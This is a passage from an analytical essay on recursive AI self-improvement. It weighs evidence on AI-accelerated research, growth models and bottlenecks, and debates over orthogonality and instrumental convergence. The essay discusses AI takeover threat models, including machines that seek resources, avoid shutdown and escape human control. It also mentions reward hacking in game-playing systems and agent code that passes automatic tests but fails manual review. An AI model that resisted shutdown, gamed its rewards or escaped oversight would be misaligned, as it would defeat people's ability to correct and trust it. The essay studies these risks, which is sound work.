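In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, a method known as shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't yet public. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

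Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly if it differs from their own. Anthropic has also trained stronger models since July. Still, many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also expected AI to be better at carrying out research than at deciding what research was worth doing. METR saw a smaller version of the same problem in 2025, when it gave an AI agent some of the tasks from its trial. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

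OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents still need people. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the intern's work and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

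Anthropic's leaders describe their own systems in similar terms. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's promises to slow down, quotes the essay. The blog's author suspects that such warnings serve the company's interests. That is a stronger reason to be careful with Amodei's forecast than with his admission that AI can't do it yet, which would do little to impress investors.

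### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes this gap as the difference between weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is an important input in making more and better versions of itself, as when metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for new track. It is strong when a technology can plan and build its successor by itself. Ball thinks that weak recursion is normal in the history of technology and that strong recursion has never happened.

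Ball argues that METR's study is good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic, and that neither the study nor anything OpenAI and Anthropic have published shows strong recursion. He works at OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, but says his post reflects only his own views.

Ball asks who specifies the tasks that METR calls "well-specified tasks", and suspects that human researchers usually do, following goals set by managers. But METR uses the phrase for the kind of task on which Anthropic's models are getting better, such as the questions in a benchmark. Who wrote those questions doesn't show whether people or machines did the research that improved the models. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which is better support for Ball's conclusion.

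His other reason concerns computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need compute to run trained models (inference). Anthropic's AI uses inference compute to write code, design experiments and generate training data, and Ball observes that every leading company has enormously expanded its inference compute since METR's baseline period. He therefore thinks that Anthropic is partly buying the acceleration, and that its capital limits how far the acceleration can go.

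METR's defenders can answer that this describes how AI speeds up research and doesn't offer a rival explanation. Anthropic pays for inference to run its AI workers, just as a company pays salaries to its engineers, and engineers who double the pace of research are still responsible for the speedup. METR also had data on Anthropic's spending on AI agents, so it didn't ignore inference. But Ball is right that the cost matters. If each further gain requires much more spending, the acceleration may not sustain itself, which would be a problem for premise 3.

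Another answer is that even weak recursion may be dangerous. Rodriguez points out that if each model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next. They could approve every step and still fall behind on safety checks. METR's objection to the February risk report also concerned acceleration before full automation.

Ball accepts much of this. He thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has, and could significantly raise the risks in fields such as biology and computer security. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because safety research depends on AI too. But he says letting AI control the development of its successors would be a bad idea, and he supports laws against it. His disagreement with people who fear recursive self-improvement is mostly about how close strong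 recursion is and what to do about the weak kind, and he doesn't claim that strong recursion would be safe.

### What this does to the distance reply

The evidence supports a modest form of premise 2, in which AI noticeably speeds up AI research. This has probably already happened at Anthropic, although the size of the effect is uncertain and much of the evidence is secret. Little evidence so far supports the stricter form, based on Daniel Eth's definition, in which AI can substitute for any remote researcher at a leading company. Premise 2 is about what a general AI could do, so the failures of today's narrower systems don't refute either form.

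These findings weaken the reply that general AI is far away, because AI has begun to speed up AI research before anyone has built a general AI. A critic can still say that the argument depends on AI that does research without people, and that such AI is far away. Kirgis and colleagues' results and OpenAI's record of human intervention are some evidence for that.

In an extrapolation included in thezvi's post, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His dates deserve little confidence because they rest on a short series of ratings made by the company's own models. But anyone who expects this automation to take many decades would need a reason to think that progress in handing research over to AI will soon stop.

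The case for waiting often also depends on clear signs appearing early enough for people to prepare. Anthropic had a threshold for this purpose and a team tracking it. In August it said publicly that AI hadn't doubled the pace of its research, while privately allowing that it might have. In November METR concluded that the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on models it had yet to build. If a company with full access to its own data can't easily tell whether it has passed a warning sign, people outside it shouldn't count on seeing one in time.

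## Whether gains from automated research would compound

A critic can accept that people will build a general AI and that it will do AI research, but deny that the research would lead to superintelligence. Such a critic could answer the conditional directly by disputing premise 3, that the research would improve AI at a compounding rate, or premise 4, that compounding improvement would go far enough to reach superintelligence.

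Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. But the better machine may face a harder problem, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements. Whether gains compound depends on whether the researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

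### Chollet, Walsh and Thorstad on diminishing returns

Chollet argued in his 2017 essay that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists invent computers and instruments that help later scientists, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his view science advances at a roughly constant rate. If he is right, the returns on additional scientists and better tools must be diminishing steeply.

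Science gives researchers better tools but doesn't change their brains, whereas an AI that improved AI would be improving the researchers themselves, so the comparison with science leaves out part of the loop. Whether progress looks constant also depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on a player's odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. A critic who says that progress is only linear therefore needs a reason to choose a scale on which it looks linear.

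Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that if each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before, even endless improvements would never take them beyond double their original intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that such machines could still be superhuman. He is right, but that isn't enough to support premise 4, because double human intelligence is far short of the hundredfold that Chalmers used to illustrate superintelligence. Walsh's example is weakened by the fact that he chose the factor of a half to make a point and didn't measure it.

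A post on the Princeton CITP blog also disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In its example, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Smarter machines would then make faster progress, but intelligence after time T would grow like T log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. The author, who has studied computational complexity theory, finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but doesn't claim to know. This casts doubt on "unquestionably" but doesn't show that an explosion won't happen.

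The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He contends that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth and that its defenders haven't given strong enough evidence to expect it. His reasons are that good ideas get harder to find, a single slow stage can hold up a whole process, and computers will eventually reach physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in performance, although some of his examples, such as chess, depend on the choice of scale in the way Ord describes.

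The usual evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Defenders of the self-improvement argument can reply that, in the same four-decade record, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times. If denser chips had supplied the research effort in proportion to their density, each doubling would have provided much more effort than the next one needed.

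This reply also has limits. Chips are not AI software, and Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom measures research effort by spending, which includes equipment, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less. But the record shows that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort grows fast enough. Thorstad's objection and any answer to it therefore need estimates of how fast effort would grow and how fast ideas would get harder to find.

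### The standard growth model

Most recent work on the question adapts an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation, with k for the productivity of each researcher, it is

dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and L is the amount of research labour. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make twice as much progress. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage falls as the software gets better.

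With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth therefore slows down. Automation changes this because better software also supplies more labour. Let A measure efficiency, meaning how much research work the AI does with each unit of computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power. The AI labour available is then L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = k C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

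Ord calls the new exponent r, so r = 1 + λ − β. If C stays constant, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). It rises as the software improves if r is above 1, stays the same if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1. r is above 1 exactly when λ > β, meaning the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Other papers, including the one by Chan and colleagues, use r for the ratio λ/β. Both versions of r exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values can differ. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for example, Ord's r is 0 and the ratio is 0.5. The post *The AI explosion might never happen* explains the ratio as the number of times output doubles when the total research input to date doubles. Below, r means Ord's exponent, and the ratio is written as λ/β.

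### Large gains without an explosion

The difference between an r just above 1 and one just below it is easiest to see with numbers. Take the simplest version of the equation, dA/dt = A^r, with A starting at 1 and time in years:

| Year | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 172 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | Infinite |

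When r is 1.1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/10)^10, which goes to infinity at year 10. When r is 0.8, it is A = (1 + t/5)^5, and the annual growth rate keeps falling, reaching a third of its initial value by year 10. Even without an explosion, the software is by then 243 times as efficient as at the start, so the same chips could do the work of 243 times as many AI researchers.

A critic who proves that r is below 1 has therefore ruled out an explosion but not very large gains. Nor has the critic refuted premise 3, which says only that the gains from one round increase the gains from the next. When r is 0.8, for example, the percentage gain shrinks each year but the absolute gain keeps growing. To refute premise 3 within this model, a critic would have to show that r is zero or less.

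These figures also assume a fast start, with efficiency more than doubling in the first year, and the 243-fold gain is in efficiency, not intelligence. Ord says the model describes a "labour explosion", with ever more workers of the same ability. He regards it as a lower bound, because the AI workers could also try to make themselves more intelligent. The model's simple form also rules out some of the critics' cases, such as Walsh's series, in which progress approaches a ceiling. In the model, diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it. A defender can't use the model to answer Walsh, because it assumes there is no ceiling.

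After a year, the three columns of the table are still close together, so early data can't easily show which one is correct. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random times. Their formula gives the number of improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. With improvements of 10 per cent each, r = 1.39 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the observer must see roughly 29, by which time the software is about 16 times as good. The formula assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and already knows how fast each alternative would go, whereas real observers see only occasional releases.

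### Generation time and limits

Taken literally, an r above 1 means infinite progress by a particular date. Ord isn't sure that anyone working on the subject expects this, and he shows that it is harder to achieve than the equation suggests. In the equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or machines first have to design, train and deploy the next system, and Ord calls this delay the generation time.

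He proves that capability goes to infinity by a fixed date only under two conditions. The total gains from successive generations must grow without limit, and the generations must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, would meet the second condition. Generations that last 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on wouldn't, because their total length grows without limit. If generations can't get shorter than some minimum, capability can't reach infinity by a fixed date, even if each generation brings enormous gains. Li and colleagues reach the same result for models with a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect.

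Progress could still be very fast if each generation took some minimum time. If that minimum were a month and each generation doubled the software's efficiency, efficiency could double up to twelve times a year, a 4,096-fold increase. In Ord's most plausible scenario, progress accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, with years of progress in months or less, could happen during the first two phases.

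In practice, however, the minimum matters a lot. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs can take three months or more, and that nobody knows how far AI could shorten them. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, but there may be a limit to how much they can improve it this way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits acceleration once research is fast enough. It adds that when companies share improvements, the industry can accelerate even if no single company could do so alone. Measurements from one company could therefore underestimate the strength of the feedback loop.

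Where progress levels off matters most for premise 4. An intelligence explosion might stop before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, although writers on the subject sometimes assume it would not. Ord lists several places where it might stop, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data. A critic could accept that r is well above 1 and still hold that one of these limits lies below superintelligence, though nobody has measured where they lie.

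### Computing power as a bottleneck

In the model, research effort depends only on labour. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI researchers would too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

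Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and taxi drivers. If it is high, a shortage of one hardly matters as long as there is plenty of the other. With labour L and computing power K equally weighted and σ = 0.5, research output is

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/K).

If L and K both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the labour raises it to 1.33, and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. As L grows without limit, 1/L vanishes and output approaches 2. Unlimited AI labour would therefore at most double the pace of research until someone built more computers. Other values of σ give very different results:

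| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research work. If AI reached expert level without costing more to run, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. If σ were 0.5, nearly all of that labour would be wasted.

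Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, a measure of how easily labour and computing power can replace each other, for AI companies. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power need not prevent acceleration. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ fell to about 0. They can't tell from their data which model is right, because the models differ over how large a useful experiment must be. Without more chips, more researchers will help if small tests are good enough, but not much if a new idea needs a test nearly as large as the biggest training run.

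Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at very large scales, but also that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones. More efficient algorithms don't easily remove the need for large experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, they reduce the cost of experiments and of frontier training runs in the same proportion, so experiments stay just as large relative to those runs.

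Past progress may also have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that the main algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless computing power also grew. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers only because they expected to have them. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for and find algorithms that don't need more of it.

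The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and companies can spend the revenue from better AI on more chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that even if better software alone couldn't sustain an intelligence explosion, AI that also improved chip designs and chip factories might. A shortage of computing power is therefore a good objection to an explosion within months, but a weaker one to an explosion over many years.

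Human labour could also be a bottleneck if some research tasks prove hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency at those tasks. Models that treat greater efficiency as equivalent to extra researchers imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper finds this implausible. If the paper is right, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher won't produce an intelligence explosion, and progress will depend on whether AI can learn the tasks it can't yet do.

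### Data and experiments

Better software may also need data that no one has collected. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own training data by attempting problems and keeping the answers that a computer can verify. Much of AI research is similar, because an AI can change a program and measure the result. In biology, an AI would have to wait for slower and more expensive tests.

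In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that AI research needs data that doesn't exist yet. Much of a researcher's skill, such as judging which experiments are worth doing, comes from experience that nobody has written down. He imagines a chip manufacturer asking every employee to wear a camera and narrate their work. Collecting the recordings takes months, and the first attempt to learn from them fails. Many such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, says there are too few human experts to produce the exercises much faster.

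Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replies in the same article that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a much more efficient learning method must be possible, and Davidson expects automated researchers to find it quickly. The example does show that such a method exists, but not that AI would find it within months. Reed's argument is limited too, because he predicts that shortages of data would make an explosion take years longer, giving people more time to prepare, but doesn't claim that they would prevent one.

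Data could be a more serious obstacle to premise 4 than to premise 3. Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress depends only on the narrow abilities. AI could therefore get rapidly better at making AI more efficient while its broad abilities improved slowly for lack of data. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that then improved everything else.

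They also expect short bursts of progress that end when AI runs out of the improvements it is good at making. For instance, a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can at most double its speed. Such a burst could look like the beginning of an explosion, especially on benchmarks.

Physical experiments add another delay. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that test hypotheses one at a time. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took 902 units of time to finish when tests were as slow as physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when they were digital. More intelligence couldn't remove this delay because, in the simulation, it affects which test an agent chooses but not how long the test takes. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital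 work, so the argument is stronger against a machine that invents new weapons or medicines overnight than against one that improves software.

### The 2026 estimates

Several papers from 2026 try to estimate how strong the loop is or could become. They use different methods, and they don't all ask about the same stage of automation:

| Source | Stage | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all software research | Past returns to research effort | Progress ten times as fast after about 1.5 years |
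| Cunningham and colleagues | Today | Reported productivity compared with a threshold | About 9 per cent per point of capability, where 15 is needed |
| Naam | Today | Current data on the strength of the loop | Loop must be 5 to 10 times stronger |

Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, rely on estimates of λ/β that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and all of them imply that progress would accelerate after full automation. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

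Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals for λ/β are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting published authors, which may miss people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period they studied, and if some of the apparent progress in software came from that growth, the true ratio is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could also be higher.

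The value λ = 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, β would be about 0.72. Progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. In their model this requires

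(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each additional point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is a small step, equal to the difference between the scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

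Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI has reached this threshold using an Anthropic survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The company's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when AI probably gave programmers almost no benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, below the threshold of 15. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even lower.

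But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average gain would still be 9 per cent a point, but each of the last 4 points would have added 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gains per point are probably rising. Their result is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak over the past two years than that it is too weak now. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether the loop is still too weak, because the company's computing power was growing too.

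Naam is more sceptical. He expects AI eventually to improve itself without people, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. In OpenAI's own data, its models completed without help only 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A research project consists of many such tasks, and at that rate a model would complete ten in a row only about 22 per cent of the time, if the tasks were independent. In practice an AI can notice some of its mistakes and try again, but good results on short tasks still don't guarantee good results on long ones.

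Naam estimates that the loop must be 5 to 10 times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues put the shortfall at less than a factor of two. Most of this difference could come from how much they think AI raises productivity. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points, instead of a fourfold gain. Someone who distrusts the reports of Anthropic's staff could therefore accept the model and still reach an answer like Naam's.

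In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include research outside software in their model. Progress in one kind of research helps the others, and the extra wealth it creates pays for more research. They simulated a world in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. They call the simulation simple, and Ord's objection about generation times could also be raised against its infinite growth. But it shows how an explosion could occur even if software alone couldn't sustain one.

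These papers aren't independent. Whitfill produced some of the estimates behind Chan and colleagues' result and also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Basil Halperin co-wrote both economic models, and Tom Davidson signed the paper by Chan and colleagues and led the one on innovation networks. Their agreement that an explosion is possible therefore comes partly from one small group of researchers.

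### Disagreements about data and about the model

The estimates conflict less than they appear to. A feedback loop too weak for gains to compound today could become strong enough once AI does all the research, if each advance in AI then made research much more productive than it does now. A critic who uses Naam's figure against the argument that a general AI could improve itself has to show that the loop would still be too weak after full automation.

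Some of the remaining disagreement is about data, and the answer can depend on one uncertain number, the rate at which algorithms improve. If AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues' condition becomes that the return to research exceeds 1. They estimate the return at about 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. Fully automated research would then be at the threshold, whereas Ho and Whitfill's estimates put it above. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With the same growth in inputs, the return would be about 2.1, and the threshold for today's loop would fall from 15 per cent a point to about 7, below their figure of 9 per cent.

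Even perfect records of past research would not settle some other disagreements. One is whether more copies of an AI can replace a better AI. Chan and colleagues assume for simplicity that greater ability is equivalent to a proportionate number of extra researchers, but they allow that there may be no number of mediocre researchers who could equal a genius. If so, their model undervalues gains in ability and overvalues extra copies. Another is whether the equations would still hold during an explosion, when growth would be many times faster than the few per cent a year on which economists have tested them.

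Better data could settle the first kind of disagreement fairly soon. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to research teams, which would show how well one can replace the other. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish what they spend on running AI for research, since Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on this.

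## Whether self-improvement would make AI dangerous

Even if AI improves itself and the gains compound until they produce superintelligence, the argument still depends on premise 5, that superintelligence would put humanity at serious risk. A critic can accept the earlier premises and reply that such a machine would be harmless, or that people would stop it in time.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

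Defenders of premise 5 usually rely on two theses that distinguish an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which it pursues to achieve something else.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate it with chess computers, which differ in ability but all have the same goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence that turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips because its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

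The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with different goals, such as making paperclips and proving theorems, would have reasons to pursue many of the same means. Both machines would do better with more energy and computers, and neither could finish if someone switched it off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own thinking and protecting one's goals from change among these means. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Stuart Russell thinks that anything with a definite objective will automatically act as if it also had instrumental goals.

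The usual argument depends on both the orthogonality thesis and the convergence thesis. If only orthogonality were true, a superintelligence might pursue a goal such as counting grains of sand without harming anyone. It might also gather vast resources but spend them on our welfare, if only convergence were true. If both are true, a machine could be indifferent to people and have reasons to take the resources they need.

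But orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that defenders support this modest claim but then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown. The criticism is fair. To show that the risk is serious, defenders need evidence about the goals that real training methods would produce.

Some evidence of this kind comes from reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems by rewarding them for achieving a measurable result. Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that these methods work for almost any reward, however pointless. Systems trained to play video games have often found ways to collect the reward without playing as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence,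 and whether systems trained in other ways have goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't make superintelligence safe. A tiger's intelligence is tied to its values too, and tigers still kill deer. The objection works better against a machine that cares only about paperclips than against one with richer values that conflict with ours.

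### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think that orthogonality is true, and so is the claim that superintelligence would escape human control, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can do, including thinking about which goals are worth having.
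2. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.
3. If each claim keeps its own sense, nothing follows from the two together.
4. If both use the general sense, orthogonality is doubtful, because an agent that can think about its goals might revise them.
5. If both use the instrumental sense, losing control is doubtful, because a system that only finds means to a given goal may be unable to look beyond its task.
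6. So no single sense of "intelligence" makes both claims true.

Step 5 may seem the least obvious. AlphaZero already has superhuman instrumental intelligence in the small domain of chess and Go, but it knows nothing about the world beyond the board and threatens no one. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it could win more games with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer is considering the situation outside the game, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence, and they see no reason why it would stop there. They argue that if a vastly improved Go program can realise that it can't win when switched off, it should also be able to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

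The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals but thinks it would rarely change them. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal.

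He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switched to preserving ecosystems, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its final goal for the sake of paperclips, so even reasoning about final goals can be instrumental.

Müller and Cannon invited criticism in an online forum. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a commenter similarly argued that an agent can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. A Go program, for example, could know that killing people makes them suffer and still care only about Go.

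The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't recognise that another goal was better and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never really been its final goal. This is true by definition, and he concedes that his appeal to stable goals is somewhat circular. His answer doesn't show that the machines people build will have final goals in this strict sense. Humans may not have them, since they sometimes change their minds about what matters most.

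The argument can still be restated with one sense of "intelligence" throughout, namely the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of real situations:

1. Self-improvement could make an AI far better than people at achieving goals in almost any situation.
2. This ability doesn't guarantee that the AI's goals will include human welfare, even after reflection.
3. Most goals that leave out human welfare would give the AI reasons to take resources and avoid shutdown.
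4. An AI with that ability and those reasons could escape human control, with catastrophic results.

The ability in step 1 includes skill at moral reasoning, since a machine that couldn't follow such reasoning would be bad at predicting people. Step 2 is about what would motivate the machine, so the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found no longer matters. They could still reject step 2, but would need a reason to expect reflection to lead to goals that are safe for us.

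The restated argument also claims less than the one the critics attacked. In the forum discussion, one of the critics confirmed that they had meant a superintelligence would "definitely" be out of control, and granted that the argument may not require this. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how likely each step is.

### Mitchell on shared values

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes step 2. In a 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". If people developed a superintelligent system, she said, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values", and she gave the example that killing all humans is not right.

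Some evidence supports her. In a blog summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations may be so closely tied to other learning that it would be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system. But the people in Aaronson's example had similar human social instincts and grew up among other people, so they are weak evidence about a machine without either.

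Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone else at answering moral questions, but argues that it might still have no motive to act on the answers.

A more ambitious version of Mitchell's reply closes this gap with three philosophical claims: there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right is thereby motivated to do it. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and grants that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the first claim, and 41 per cent the third. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that people who accept the first claim are more likely to reject the third, so the true figure is probably lower.

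Dung argues that even if all three claims were true, they wouldn't protect us. The third claim is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, philosophers who hold this view would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The view doesn't rule out an intelligent machine behaving this way.

An objectively moral machine might not be safe for humans either. Häggström cites Bostrom, who discusses the possibility that pleasure is all that matters morally. A superintelligence that acted on this would have reason to turn as much matter as it could, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure.

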